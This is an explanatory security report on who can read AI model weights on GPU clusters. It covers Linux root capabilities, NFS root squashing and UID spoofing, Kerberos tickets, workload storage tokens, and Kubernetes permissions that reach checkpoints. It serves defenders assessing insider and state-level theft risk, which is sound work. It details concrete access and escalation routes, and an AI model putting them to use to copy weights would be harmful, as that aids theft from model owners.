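# Cluster administrators and root on GPU nodes as access to AI model weights

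## Where a model's weights sit in a GPU cluster and who administers it

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Companies train and run these models on clusters of servers, called nodes. Each node typically holds several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. The administrators who keep a cluster working have broad powers over its machines. These powers often let them read whatever the machines are working on, including the weights, whether or not anyone intended that.

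Weights are worth stealing because a thief avoids nearly all the expense of making them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). These figures are for older models, but the large gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it does not depend on them. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on protecting data centres, adds that a thief can remove the model's safety training.

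RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts model weights, which form a distinct digital artifact, with research ideas, which leak through conversations and half-seen screens. This difference helps defenders, because they can ask of any cluster where the copies of the weights are and who can access them.

### Root, containers and orchestrators

GPU nodes generally run Linux. Every running program, or process, belongs to a user account, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks that account's permissions when the process opens a file or tries to interfere with another process. One account, root, is exempt from the ordinary checks. Administrators need such an account to install drivers, attach disks and kill programs that hang.

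Most AI software runs in containers. A container bundles a program with the libraries it needs, and the kernel gives it a private view of files, processes and network. A container looks like a separate machine from the inside, but all the containers on a node share that node's kernel, and their isolation does not restrict root on the node.

An orchestrator is the software that decides which programs run on which nodes. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture*, the official description of one widely used orchestrator, describes a cluster as a control plane and worker nodes. An engineer who wants to start an inference server, the program that answers queries with a trained model, sends a request to the API server, the front end of the control plane. The API server records the request in a database called etcd, and a scheduler picks a suitable node for the pod (one or more containers that run together).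 On that node, an agent called the kubelet makes sure the containers are running, and a container runtime launches them, so the engineer never logs in to the node. In managed Kubernetes services, the cloud provider runs the control plane.

Slurm, the other relevant orchestrator, originated in supercomputing. *Overview*, by Slurm's main developer, SchedMD, describes a central manager, slurmctld, which keeps the queue of jobs and allocates nodes to them, and a background program on every node, slurmd. SchedMD compares slurmd to a remote shell because it waits for work, executes it, returns the status and waits for more. A single controller therefore has a lot of power over what runs on the nodes. Administrators use scontrol to change the cluster's configuration and state, and sacctmgr to manage the database of users and accounts.

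Some organisations run both Slurm and Kubernetes. SchedMD also maintains Slinky, which runs Slurm on top of Kubernetes. Techzine's *Nvidia acquires SchedMD developer of workload manager Slurm* explains that this saves organisations from running separate clusters. Kubernetes administrators and Slurm administrators can then end up with power over the same nodes. SchedMD now belongs to NVIDIA, which says it will keep Slurm open source and vendor-neutral.

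### The life of a checkpoint

During training, the weights are in GPU memory and change at every step. Hardware fails often enough in large runs that the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and usually the optimizer state (running statistics the program needs to resume training). The program copies the checkpoint from GPU memory to shared storage that the other nodes can reach over the network.

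Encryption protects weights best while they are in storage. Google's cloud storage encrypts everything by default, and Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* (GKE is the company's managed Kubernetes service) gives customers the option of controlling the keys themselves and advises them to keep all keys outside the cluster. On a company's own hardware, encryption depends on what the storage administrators have set up. RAND calls for 256-bit encryption and a key management system from the second of its five security levels upward. If the key is held in a separate service, someone who steals a drive can't read the data on it. But any job that loads or saves a checkpoint needs storage credentials, and the storage system usually decrypts files for any caller with valid credentials.

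Operators often keep a copy of the weights on fast drives inside the node, because pulling a terabyte or more across the network at each restart takes time. Encrypting these drives is optional. If they are encrypted, the system unlocks them when the node starts and keeps the key in the kernel's memory or the drive's own controller. Encryption therefore protects the weights on a drive that has been removed from the node, but while the node is running, only file permissions protect them, and any process allowed to open the file gets readable data.

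Local copies are also easy to lose track of. RAND says at its second level that weights must not become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". It accepts that researchers may have made untracked copies, and says the organisation should either prevent these or search for them. At the third level, it allows weights only in a small number of centrally managed locations. Weights may not be kept on laptops from the second level up, although Thiergart said in May 2025 that some researchers at AI companies still had weights on theirs.

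When a training job or inference server starts, it usually reads the weight files into host memory, the working memory of the node's main processor, and passes them on to GPU memory. On a standard node, the weights are readable in both places. A GPU produces output by multiplying its input by the weights, layer after layer, so encrypted weights must be decrypted before the first multiplication. An inference server then keeps the readable weights in memory for as long as it runs, and encryption at rest does not protect these copies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, calls for tamper protection on GPU memory for this reason, and also for encryption on the links between GPUs. Hardware that shields memory from the rest of the node exists, but its protection has gaps.

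Clusters load a model's weights from storage onto GPUs many times. Thiergart and colleagues name four kinds of work that need the weights directly: training, inference, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). Each loads its own copy.

### Splitting a model across GPUs

A frontier model does not fit on one GPU. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. A GPU with 192 gigabytes of memory holds less than a tenth of that, so the model needs at least two nodes of eight such GPUs. Engineers can divide a model by giving each GPU a run of consecutive layers (pipeline parallelism) or a slice of each large matrix within a layer (tensor parallelism). Large training runs combine the two.

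Splitting a model across nodes is a weak safeguard, even though a person on one node sees only a fragment. Operators often compress models for inference, and at four bits per weight the example model shrinks to half a terabyte and fits on a single node. RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief would copy only four bits of each weight anyway, because such versions still perform decently. It also warns that part of a model, perhaps a quarter, might be dangerous on its own, because many models consist of partly separate "experts". An administrator with root on one node also usually has it on the cluster's other nodes.

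### Who administers what

Job titles vary, and in a small company one person may hold several of these roles.

- Platform engineers build and maintain the cluster: the Kubernetes control plane, the system image from which each node starts, the connections to storage. They commonly have root on the nodes and the highest Kubernetes role.
- On-call reliability engineers get the alert when a run crashes at night, and often have to log in to the failing node to find out why. RAND mentions them by name among the staff whose configuration errors could expose weights.
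- Scheduler administrators look after Slurm: its queues, its limits, its user accounts.
- Hardware technicians replace drives, GPUs and cables. They may have no login at all, but they have their hands on the machine, and some can use its management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the server or open its console remotely.
- Cloud-provider staff run the physical hosts and the storage service where a company rents its cluster, and often the Kubernetes control plane as well.

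Google Cloud publishes a division of responsibilities for such a cluster. Google owns the underlying infrastructure. The customer's platform administrators encrypt data, authorise users and programs, and isolate tenants from one another. The model's owner is responsible for protecting the weights. This division of duties gives little indication of who can read what. The model's owner may have no say over who gets root on the nodes that load the weights.

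### Permission and de facto access

An organisation explicitly grants people permission to access the weights, for instance by adding their names to a storage bucket's access list. Someone has de facto access if they can read the weights through some other power, without that permission.

Suppose the access list for a checkpoint contains four researchers and the service account of an inference server. A reliability engineer who is not on the list cannot download the file from storage. But when the inference server loads the weights onto a node where she has root, which she needs for replacing failed GPUs, she can read them there. The storage log shows only the server's legitimate request. An auditor who relied on the access list would miss her access, even though every entry on the list is correct.

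Google Cloud's Confidential GKE Nodes encrypt memory in hardware, but Google's guidance states that they do not protect against authorised users with node-level access. Google recommends tightly restricting those users' shell access to containers, remote login to nodes and node-level debugging.

Counting only the people named in a storage system's permissions can miss others who have root. At its third security level, RAND recommends that even authorised users have no direct read access outside a sealed-off network, and that no more than 20 people be able to make copies. (Experts disagree about how small such numbers must be.) A company could list 20 people in its storage system and claim to meet the target while 60 more have root. That would misread RAND, which counts as "sensitive interactions" any contact with code that can access the weights, or with code or configuration that affects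 the system's security, including the configuration that platform engineers routinely edit.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND drew on interviews with about thirty experts to define five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each matched to a class of attacker it calls an operational capacity category (OC1 to OC5). A system reaches a level when it can likely stop the matching class of attacker, and each level includes all the measures of the lower levels.

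| Level | Attacker class | What the system should stop |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and untargeted mass attacks by more experienced ones |
| SL2 | OC2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals, at moderate effort or without a specific target |
| SL3 | OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees and industrial spies |
| SL4 | OC4 | Most standard operations by leading state cyber institutions, which can mount more than 100 a year |
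| SL5 | OC5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

RAND softens the test for SL5 to whether one could plausibly claim success. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND says its lists of measures are meant for calibration and are not a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously slow an OC5 operation.

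Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs had roughly finished SL2 and were working towards a solid SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. She stressed that this was her own impression, since labs do not publish their level, and the estimate is now well over a year old.

Administrators become part of the threat at SL3. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The insider at SL3 is typically someone with a grievance or a buyer. At SL4 the attacker is a state's cyber service, which has more ways to use administrators. It can recruit them under a false identity, threaten their families, or take over their laptops without their knowledge, so their honesty is no longer enough to protect the weights. RAND's response at SL4 is to stop trusting software assurances and general-purpose hardware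 at critical points and to build the protection into specialised hardware. Root is a software privilege on general-purpose hardware, so it falls within what RAND stops trusting. SL5 would move training and most research on the weights onto completely isolated networks, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. The question of administrators is therefore most pressing at SL4, where the attacker is already a state but the cluster still has managed connections to the outside world and a staff who keep it running.

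## What root on a GPU node can read

Root's power on a Linux machine is divided into separate permissions, called capabilities. The Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists about forty. Most, such as those for setting the clock or restarting the machine, have nothing to do with secrets. The few that matter most for weights let a program ignore file permissions, read and write the memory of any other program, take on any user's identity, or load new code into the kernel. An administrator who logs in as root normally has every capability.

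Someone with root on a GPU node can get to the weights through the memory of running processes, GPU memory, the files the node can reach, or the credentials its workloads hold. Logging in is only one way to become root. Some Kubernetes permissions can be used to gain root, Slurm runs certain administrator scripts as root, and a flaw in the software that connects containers to GPUs can let a workload escape its container and become root on the node.

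### The memory of running processes

Linux lets one program read another's memory as though it were a file, as *proc_pid_mem(5)* in the Linux man-pages describes. Debuggers depend on this access. When a training run hangs after three weeks, an engineer wants to inspect the stuck processes before killing them, because the evidence disappears when they stop.

According to the Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)*, the kernel checks permissions before it lets one process inspect another. A process may always inspect itself. To inspect another, it must run under the same user and group IDs as the target, and the target must not have marked itself as closed to inspection, as some programs that hold passwords or keys do. A process with the capability CAP_SYS_PTRACE passes both tests automatically. The kernel then grants access unless a loaded security module denies it.

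Root has CAP_SYS_PTRACE, so it can read an inference server's memory even if the server runs under its own account or marks itself non-dumpable. Only a security module can prevent this, and whether one does depends on how the node is configured.

The amount of weight data that root can find in host memory varies. An inference server may discard the copy in host memory once it has loaded the weights onto the GPUs. Some servers keep part of the model in host memory for as long as they run because the whole model doesn't fit on the GPUs. Training programs usually copy the weights back through host memory whenever they save a checkpoint.

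Containers don't change what the host's root can read. To the host's root, a container's processes are ordinary entries in the node's process list, and its files are stored in directories on the node's disks. A user namespace gives a container its own root account with no power over the rest of the machine, but it doesn't restrict the host's root. The kernel checks whether the caller has CAP_SYS_PTRACE in the target's namespace, and the host's root does because its capabilities extend to every namespace created beneath its own.

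### GPU memory

Programs on a GPU can't normally read each other's data, because the GPU driver gives each one its own region of memory. But root installs the driver. Linux man-pages list loading and unloading kernel modules among root's capabilities, along with administrative operations on many device drivers. Someone who can replace the driver can also change how it separates programs' memory. This takes unusual skill, and swapping the driver would interrupt every job on the node. The exposed memory would also mix weights, intermediate results and cached conversations, with no labels to tell them apart.

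Root can get the weights more easily through the workload's own process. The program that loaded the weights onto the GPU has the address of each matrix and is allowed to copy the matrices back, as a training program does at every checkpoint. Root can control that program because the capability that lets a debugger read a process's memory also lets it change that memory and the instructions the process runs next. The copy request then comes from an authorized program, so the driver accepts it. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield a program's memory from the host, is the main attempt to block both approaches.

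### Local disks and network storage

While a node is running, only file permissions protect the files on its own drives, even if the drives are encrypted, and root has a capability that bypasses those permissions. A cached checkpoint stays readable after the job that used it has ended, until somebody deletes it, whereas the copy in memory normally disappears when the process stops.

Most checkpoints are on shared storage, where a separate server controls who can read each file. This seems to limit what root on the node can read. Under NFS, a common protocol for sharing files over a network, the server by default treats a request from a node's root as coming from an unprivileged user called "nobody". Administrators call this root squashing, and Red Hat's *File Permissions*, a page from the company's Linux guides, recommends never disabling it if possible.

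Root squashing protects files that only root may read. Checkpoints are seldom among them, because training jobs run under ordinary accounts, which own the files. Root on the node can take on the user ID of such an account, and the server then treats its requests as coming from a user entitled to the file. Red Hat acknowledges on the same page, just before recommending root squashing, that anyone with root on the client can switch user and reach any file on the share.

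The server accepts this because NFS traditionally identifies users by plain numbers that the node fills in itself. Each request carries a user ID, a group ID and up to sixteen further group IDs. *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default*, a standard from the IETF, which maintains the internet's protocols, lists the weaknesses of this scheme: nobody signs the numbers, and no authority verifies them. The server relies on the node's kernel to send the correct IDs, and root can make that kernel send any ID.

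The standard encrypts the connection and lets both machines prove their identity with certificates, which stops an outsider on the network from posing as a node. It doesn't stop root on a genuine node, because the certificate identifies the machine, and the user IDs sent over the encrypted connection are still unverified. The server can refuse certain user IDs from certain machines, which helps if a node doesn't need the weights, but a training node does.

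#### When users must prove who they are

A user ID alone is no longer enough when each user has to authenticate cryptographically, which NFS can require through Kerberos. Under Kerberos, a user proves their identity, typically with a password, and receives a ticket that is valid for a limited time. According to *gssd(8)*, the Linux manual page for the program that handles these tickets on the node, requests from root go out by default under the machine's own credential, which limits what root can reach. If root takes on a researcher's user ID, the node looks for that researcher's ticket, and without one the server should refuse the request.

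If the researcher has a job running on the node, though, the ticket is probably there. According to the Linux man-pages, credentials are typically stored in local temporary files with well-known names, which root can read. The machine's credential can be kept in memory instead, but root can read that too. With Kerberos, then, root can impersonate only people with a usable credential on that node, rather than everyone with an account. This is a large gain on a node that only runs data-cleaning scripts, but on a node that is training the model, those people include the one whose account can read the checkpoints.

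Long jobs weaken the protection further. A ticket may expire in hours while a training run lasts for months, so operators often let the job renew its own access with a keytab, a file that holds the account's long-term key. Anyone who copies the keytab can keep requesting new tickets, possibly from another machine, until somebody changes the key.

The server also has to require Kerberos for reading files, not just for writing them. The storage company NetApp gives an example of a server rule that requires strong authentication for writing but allows reading with any authentication method. In the example, the server maps a request from root with a plain user ID to an anonymous user. But under the same rule, root could present the ID of a user who owns the files and read them, so checkpoints protected from tampering this way could still be copied.

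Administrators can also deliberately remove the protection. Red Hat's *Creating files as root on krb5-secured NFS* explains how to give root on one named client full privileges on a Kerberos-protected server, and warns that this effectively makes an unauthenticated local root user the server's superuser.

### Credentials held by workloads

Many clusters keep checkpoints in object storage, where a program gets a file by presenting a token or key, not a user ID that root could imitate. The workload has to hold that credential on the node, perhaps in a file, in its memory or in its environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts), and root can read all three.

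Root can often use a workload's credentials to read more than is stored on the node. An inference server may need only one version of one model, but if its token covers the whole storage bucket, root on that node can also fetch earlier checkpoints and unreleased models. Encrypting the bucket doesn't prevent this, because root can request the decrypted files as the workload.

Operators can limit the damage from a copied token by making it expire quickly, for example after an hour, and by having the storage service reject tokens sent from outside the cluster's network. Neither measure stops someone with root on the node while the job is running, because the job keeps receiving fresh tokens and its requests come from inside the network. The best limit is probably to restrict each token to one model's files, so that root can use it to read only those files.

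### How much of a model one node gives up

All this makes it tempting to say that root can read any weights. The hypothetical model with a trillion weights shows where that holds.

Suppose each weight takes one byte during inference, so the model takes up one terabyte. A server with eight GPUs of 180 gigabytes each has 1.44 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold the model and leave 440 gigabytes for the conversations in progress. Root on that one server can read the whole model for as long as the server is answering queries.

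Training spreads the model much more thinly. At two bytes per weight, the model again takes up two terabytes. Suppose the engineers train it on 128 servers with full sharding, which divides every layer evenly among all the GPUs. Each server then holds about 15.6 gigabytes of weights at rest, less than one per cent of the model. (Gradients and optimizer state take up several times as much again.) Someone who copied one server's share would have only a slice of every layer and could not run the model.

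But a GPU needs a whole layer to compute it, so as the calculation reaches each layer, every server collects the missing slices from the others, uses the layer, and then discards those slices. A server holds only a small part of the two terabytes at a time, but all of it passes through the server in a single training step. Someone with root could in principle save each layer as it passes through. This is much harder than copying a file, because it means interfering with a program that runs in lockstep with 127 other servers, where a delay on one holds up the rest.

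Other layouts do keep weights away from a node. In pipeline parallelism, each group of servers holds consecutive layers and passes only intermediate results to the next group. If the same 128 servers form 16 stages of eight, and each stage shards its own layers, every server still holds 15.6 gigabytes at rest but collects only its own stage's layers, totaling 125 gigabytes. The other fifteen-sixteenths of the model never reach it. The share at rest is the same in both layouts, so it is a poor guide to what root on a single server could see.

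Expert parallelism has a similar effect. A model built from experts sends each piece of text through only a few of them. If each server stores its own experts and the servers exchange the text's intermediate results, no server needs to receive another's experts. Each server usually still has the parts of the model that all the experts share.

A training node needs only its own part of a checkpoint when it starts, but operators commonly mount the entire checkpoint store on every node so that any node can replace a failed one and a run can resume on a different number of servers. Root on any of the 128 servers can then read the complete two terabytes from storage, however the engineers have split the model in memory. Root on a login server with no GPUs can do the same if the server mounts the store and accounts with permission to read the files use it.

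Someone with root on a node can read the weights it holds, the weights that pass through it, and any weights its users and workloads are allowed to fetch. There may be no weights to read if an operator cleared the node of jobs, files and credentials before giving that person root, and storage no longer accepts requests from the node.

### Restraining root with the node's own software

Linux divides root's power into capabilities, so operators could try giving administrators only the harmless ones, but the work often requires dangerous ones. Repairing a GPU can mean reloading its driver, and anyone who can load any kernel module they choose can change anything the kernel does. Mounting a disk requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a capability so broad that the Linux man-pages describe it as plausibly "the new root". Withholding only the capability to read other processes' memory would achieve little if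 the administrator could still switch to the user who owns those processes.

Linux has three other restraints that can bind a full root account: mandatory access control, limits on process tracing, and kernel lockdown.

#### Mandatory access control

Under ordinary permissions, a file's owner decides who may read it, but root can override that decision. Mandatory access control adds rules that apply to root as well. SELinux, a widely used example, labels processes and files and enforces a policy about which labels may interact. An operator could write a policy that lets an administrator's session restart services but not open checkpoint files or inspect the inference server. The kernel applies this policy after the ordinary permission checks and can deny access even when root has passed them.

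This is the only one of the three that can cover both files and memory. It works only while the policy stays in place, and many systems let their administrators change it. To restrict root, the policy must prevent root from changing it, relabelling files, switching to an account with more access under the policy, or booting the node with the policy turned off. It also needs constant upkeep on a cluster where researchers change their software every week.

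#### Limits on process tracing

Yama, a small security module, restricts only how one process inspects another. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Yama*, it is meant to stop a compromised chat program from reading passwords from the same user's other programs. Of its four settings, 0 leaves the ordinary rules in place. At 1, the usual default, a process can generally attach only to processes it started. Setting 2 allows only processes with CAP_SYS_PTRACE to attach, and setting 3 allows none to.

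Only setting 3 restrains root, because root has the capability that settings 1 and 2 accept. Setting 3 blocks the direct route into a running server's memory, and nobody can lower it until the node restarts. It does not protect files or stored credentials, or even everything in the process. According to Linux man-pages, Yama restricts only the stricter of the kernel's two levels of inspection, and reading a process's environment variables requires only the milder one. If the storage token is there, root can still get it. Setting 3 also prevents everyone, including a researcher whose job has hung, from attaching a debugger to a running job on that node.

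#### Kernel lockdown

Lockdown protects the kernel from root. Matthew Garrett, who spent seven years getting it into Linux, explained the reasoning in a 2020 post on his blog, mjg59. Root is a privileged user, separate from the kernel, but for decades the boundary between them was weak. This became a problem once computers began to verify at startup that their kernel was genuine, because root could alter the kernel afterwards. Lockdown closes the interfaces that make this possible. According to the Linux man page *kernel_lockdown(7)*, it blocks direct access to physical memory, direct access to devices on the PCI bus (where GPUs normally sit), and the loading of modules without a valid signature, among other things.

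Lockdown has two modes. Integrity mode stops root from changing the kernel. Confidentiality mode also stops root from reading kernel memory, which may hold secrets such as signing keys. Android's copy of the kernel source lists the restrictions this second mode adds, including bans on several tracing tools. Garrett advised general-purpose distributions against confidentiality mode. Linux can't mark which parts of kernel memory are secret, so the mode has to block access to all of it, which he considered too restrictive for people with legitimate reasons to read it. Performance engineers on a GPU cluster often have such reasons.

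An anonymous commenter on Garrett's post asked what use an untouched kernel is if root can still change every program running on it. There are good answers for a verified boot process, but the objection is largely right for weights. Weights are in files and in the memory of ordinary programs, and the restrictions listed in the Linux man-pages do not cover reading either. Confidentiality mode might hide a disk's encryption key from root, but root can read the unlocked disk without the key.

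Lockdown is still worth having because it helps protect the other two restraints, SELinux and Yama. Without it, root can load a kernel module that disables either one. Lockdown requires modules to be signed, so much depends on who has the signing key. GPU drivers often come separately from the kernel, and an operator who builds and signs them in-house may have given that key to the same engineers the policy is supposed to restrain.

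All three restraints, on a node started from a verified image, would seriously hinder an on-call engineer who has root for one night to fix a crashed run. They would do much less to stop the platform engineers who build the image, because those engineers choose the policy, the tracing limit and the lockdown mode, and can change any of them in the next version. Records kept on the node don't protect against root either, because one of the listed capabilities lets root turn off kernel auditing. An operator who wants a reliable record of what root did has to send the log to another machine as the node writes it, and make sure that root on the node has no control over that machine.

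## Kubernetes cluster-admin and the permissions equivalent to it

An administrator of a Kubernetes cluster can reach the weights without logging in to a node, by asking the API server to start containers, attach storage or issue credentials. The highest Kubernetes role, cluster-admin, permits every such request. Around ten narrower permissions can give the same access, and operators routinely grant some of them because they sound harmless.

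### How Kubernetes authorises a request

The API server first identifies the caller, which may be a person or a program. Programs in the cluster use service accounts. Each service account belongs to a namespace, a named division of the cluster that typically holds the objects of one team or project. The server then decides whether to allow the request, based on the attributes listed in Kubernetes' *Authorization*. The important ones here are the user and their groups, the verb (get, create, delete and so on), the resource the verb acts on, such as pods, and the namespace. If nothing permits the request, the server refuses it.

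Most clusters manage these permissions through role-based access control (RBAC). A role lists permitted verbs on resources. A binding gives the role to a user, group or service account, either in one namespace or across the whole cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, permissions are purely additive and there are no deny rules, so an operator can't give someone a broad role and then exclude the training namespace. A wildcard in a role also covers resource types that don't exist yet, so installing new software can expand the permissions the role grants.

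RBAC checks what kind of object a request concerns and ignores most of what the object contains. A pod's definition states which storage it mounts, which service account it uses and whether it has special powers over the node, but RBAC checks only whether the requester may create pods. Admission control, a second stage that runs after authorisation, checks the contents and can reject or change an object before the server stores it. Without suitable admission rules, anyone who may create a pod in a namespace can create any pod there.

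### Why cluster-admin reaches the weights

Suppose the storage system's access list names only the training job's account. A cluster-admin has at least four ways around it:

- She can start a pod in the training namespace that mounts the volume with the checkpoints.
- She can open a session inside the running training container, an ordinary debugging function, and read the files the job can read.
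- She can read the job's storage key from a Secret (the type of object in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys), or have the API server issue a new token in the job's name.
- She can start a privileged pod, which has nearly all the powers of a process running outside any container, and use it to become root on the node.

As with root on a node, the storage log may show nothing unusual. The API server can log the requests, but only if the operator has turned on sufficiently detailed auditing.

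Cluster-admin usually gives access to more of the model than root on one of the 128 training servers, whose memory may hold only part of it. A cluster-admin can access all 128 servers but seldom needs to, because she can mount the complete checkpoint.

Cluster-admin grants permissions only within its own cluster. It doesn't give access to an archive of old models in a bucket that no workload in the cluster can read. Someone with the role on a cluster that only runs the company website can't get any weights unless that cluster holds credentials for another one.

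### The system:masters group

Kubernetes has a built-in group, system:masters, whose members can do anything through the API server. A default binding gives the group the cluster-admin role, but the group doesn't depend on that binding. According to Trend Micro's security guidance, the group's power is hard-coded into the API server. The server approves a member's request without checking any role, so deleting every binding that mentions the group doesn't remove its members' access. Members also bypass any external authorisation service that the operator has added.

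Administrator access is harder to revoke when it comes from a client certificate, a signed file that proves its holder's identity and group membership. Kubernetes cannot revoke an individual certificate, so one that names system:masters works until it expires or until operators replace the authority that signed it, which means reissuing credentials across the cluster. Trend Micro adds that some clusters create such a certificate by default as a "break glass" credential for emergencies. An engineer who copied that file and has since changed teams may still be a full administrator, and a review of the cluster's bindings would not show it.

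Operators can at least revoke cluster-admin by deleting a binding, though they should also look for other accounts and bindings that the former administrator created. Because the role can be revoked, Kubernetes tells operators to keep people out of the group and to bind the role if they must give a person this much power. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* is stricter and advises customers not to bind cluster-admin to their own users.

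Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* suggests giving administrators a low-privilege account with the right to impersonate a more powerful one. This prevents accidents, such as deleting the wrong namespace, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who can reach the weights, because an administrator can impersonate the more powerful account at any time.

### Lesser permissions with similar reach

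The same guide lists eleven permissions that can give their holders more power than the role's name suggests. How close each comes to cluster-admin depends on what else is in the namespace or on the node.

#### Creating workloads and volumes

Someone who can create pods in a namespace can mount that namespace's Secrets and storage volumes and run pods as any of its service accounts. The Kubernetes documentation therefore says that boundaries within a namespace "should be considered weak". The built-in edit role, an obvious choice for an ordinary developer, grants all of these permissions and also lets its holder read Secrets directly.

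A permission can allow users to create pods without mentioning pods. Deployments and jobs create pods, as do many custom object types, such as a "training job" that a controller turns into a set of pods. If users can fill in the pod definition inside such an object, permission to create the object amounts to permission to create pods.

A persistent volume is a cluster-wide object that describes a piece of storage, which a pod uses through a claim in its own namespace. The storage can be a directory on the node itself, so anyone who can create arbitrary volumes can give a pod access to the node's files, including other containers' data and the kubelet's credentials. Kubernetes recommends that trusted administrators create the volumes and that everyone else only create claims. This restriction also helps protect weights, because a volume can name a network share and its creator may be able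 to point it straight at the checkpoint store.

#### The node proxy

The kubelet on each node has its own interface, through which a caller can list pods, read logs and run commands in containers. The nodes/proxy permission gives access to this interface, so its holder can run commands in every pod on the nodes it covers. Requests sent directly to the kubelet bypass the API server's audit log and admission control. Aqua Security's *Privilege Escalation from Node/Proxy Rights in Kubernetes RBAC* described the problem with examples from January 2022. It suggested a firewall around the kubelet, so that callers have to go through the API server, which logs their requests.

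On 28 January 2026, Kubernetes revised its guidance to state that the get verb on nodes/proxy is not a read-only permission. A caller can open a two-way connection to the kubelet with a request that counts as get, and the kubelet accepts commands over that connection without checking for a stronger permission. Many operators had given monitoring software only get on nodes/proxy, thinking this was safe because they reasonably assumed that get meant read.

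In version 1.36, monitoring software can do without nodes/proxy. Kubernetes (2026) announced in April that finer-grained kubelet authorisation is stable and that operators can no longer switch it off. Pod lists, health checks and configuration now have their own permissions, as metrics and logs do. According to Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization*, functions without their own permission still require nodes/proxy.

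Upgrading doesn't remove the danger, though. For compatibility, the kubelet still accepts nodes/proxy when the narrower check fails, so old grants give the same access as before. The blog post *Kubernetes 1.36 quietly buried one of the worst RBAC patterns in production* reports that Stream Security counted 69 widely used Helm charts (ready-made installation packages) that still included the permission when Kubernetes made the announcement. They included the charts for Prometheus and the Datadog Agent, two common monitoring tools. Operators have to find these grants and replace them.

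The narrower nodes/checkpoint permission is also worth restricting on GPU nodes. It lets a caller make the kubelet save a running container's state, including its host memory, to the node's disk. (These checkpoints are unrelated to model checkpoints.) By default only root on the node can read the saved file, so the permission alone doesn't disclose weights, but it can leave a lasting copy of memory that would otherwise be lost when the process stopped. Kubernetes 1.37, released in August, added experimental support for saving and restoring whole pods (Kubernetes, 2026).

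#### Secrets, tokens and certificates

The verbs get, list and watch each reveal the contents of Secrets. An operator who grants support staff list but not get, so that they can see which Secrets exist, also lets them read the contents. How much this exposes depends on whether the Secrets hold a long-lived storage key, and there may be none if workloads receive short-lived tokens when they start.

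A Kubernetes permission lets its holder request tokens for existing service accounts. Cloud storage services often accept these tokens as proof of a workload's identity, so a token for the training job's account may be enough to download its checkpoints. Even an operator who has moved every storage key out of Secrets needs to check who holds this permission.

Someone with permission both to request a client certificate and to approve the request can obtain one under almost any name, including that of one of the cluster's own components. If the operator gives the two permissions to different people, neither can do this alone.

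#### Escalate, bind and impersonate

RBAC normally stops users from creating a role more powerful than their own, or from binding themselves to one. The escalate verb lifts the first restriction and the bind verb lifts the second. Someone who has either, along with permission to edit roles or bindings across the cluster, can become cluster-admin in a few requests. Google Cloud advises against giving these verbs to any service account.

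The impersonate verb lets a caller act as another user, group or service account. An unrestricted grant lets the caller act as a member of the system:masters group. Operators can limit the grant to named identities, but until recently they couldn't limit what the caller did while impersonating them.

Constrained impersonation addresses this. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* explains that the caller needs one permission to take on a particular identity and another for each action performed under it. A support engineer could be allowed to list pods in one namespace as a researcher, but do nothing else in the researcher's name. The feature has been in beta and on by default since version 1.36, and its design proposal, Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* (2025), lists 1.38 as the target for a stable version. Like the kubelet change, it leaves existing grants as broad as before until somebody removes them,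 because the API server falls back on the old impersonate verb if the narrower check fails.

#### Admission webhooks and namespace labels

An admission webhook is a separate program that the API server calls before it stores an object. Someone who controls the webhook configuration can point the server to their own program, which can then read any object that people create or change, including Secrets. A mutating webhook can also rewrite objects, so its owner could alter a researcher's training job, which would then run with the researcher's usual access to the weights.

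A person who can edit a namespace's labels can relax its pod security and network restrictions. Kubernetes' built-in pod security check uses a label to set how strictly it restricts pods in that namespace, and network rules often use labels to determine which namespaces may communicate.

Binding cluster-admin in a single namespace is risky because it gives the holder full control over the namespace itself, including its labels. The holder could change the labels to relax the pod security check, start a privileged pod and become root on a node that also runs other teams' workloads. The built-in admin role is meant for administering a single namespace and doesn't allow changes to the namespace itself. Its holder can still access every weight file that the namespace's pods can mount.

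### Controllers, monitoring agents and GPU drivers

Programs hold many of these permissions, and people can often use them through the programs. A controller that creates training jobs for all teams, such as Slinky, Slurm's Kubernetes version, needs permission to create pods in all their namespaces. Anyone who can change the controller's settings, replace its container image or start a pod under its service account can use its permissions.

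GPU nodes tend to run more programs with root access than ordinary nodes do. Clusters often install the GPU driver from a pod, which must be privileged because it loads modules into the node's kernel. This pod typically runs as a DaemonSet, which places one copy on every suitable node. Anyone who can edit the DaemonSet, or push a new version of its image, can run code as root on the whole GPU fleet. That can include an engineer who maintains the driver image but has no Kubernetes role.

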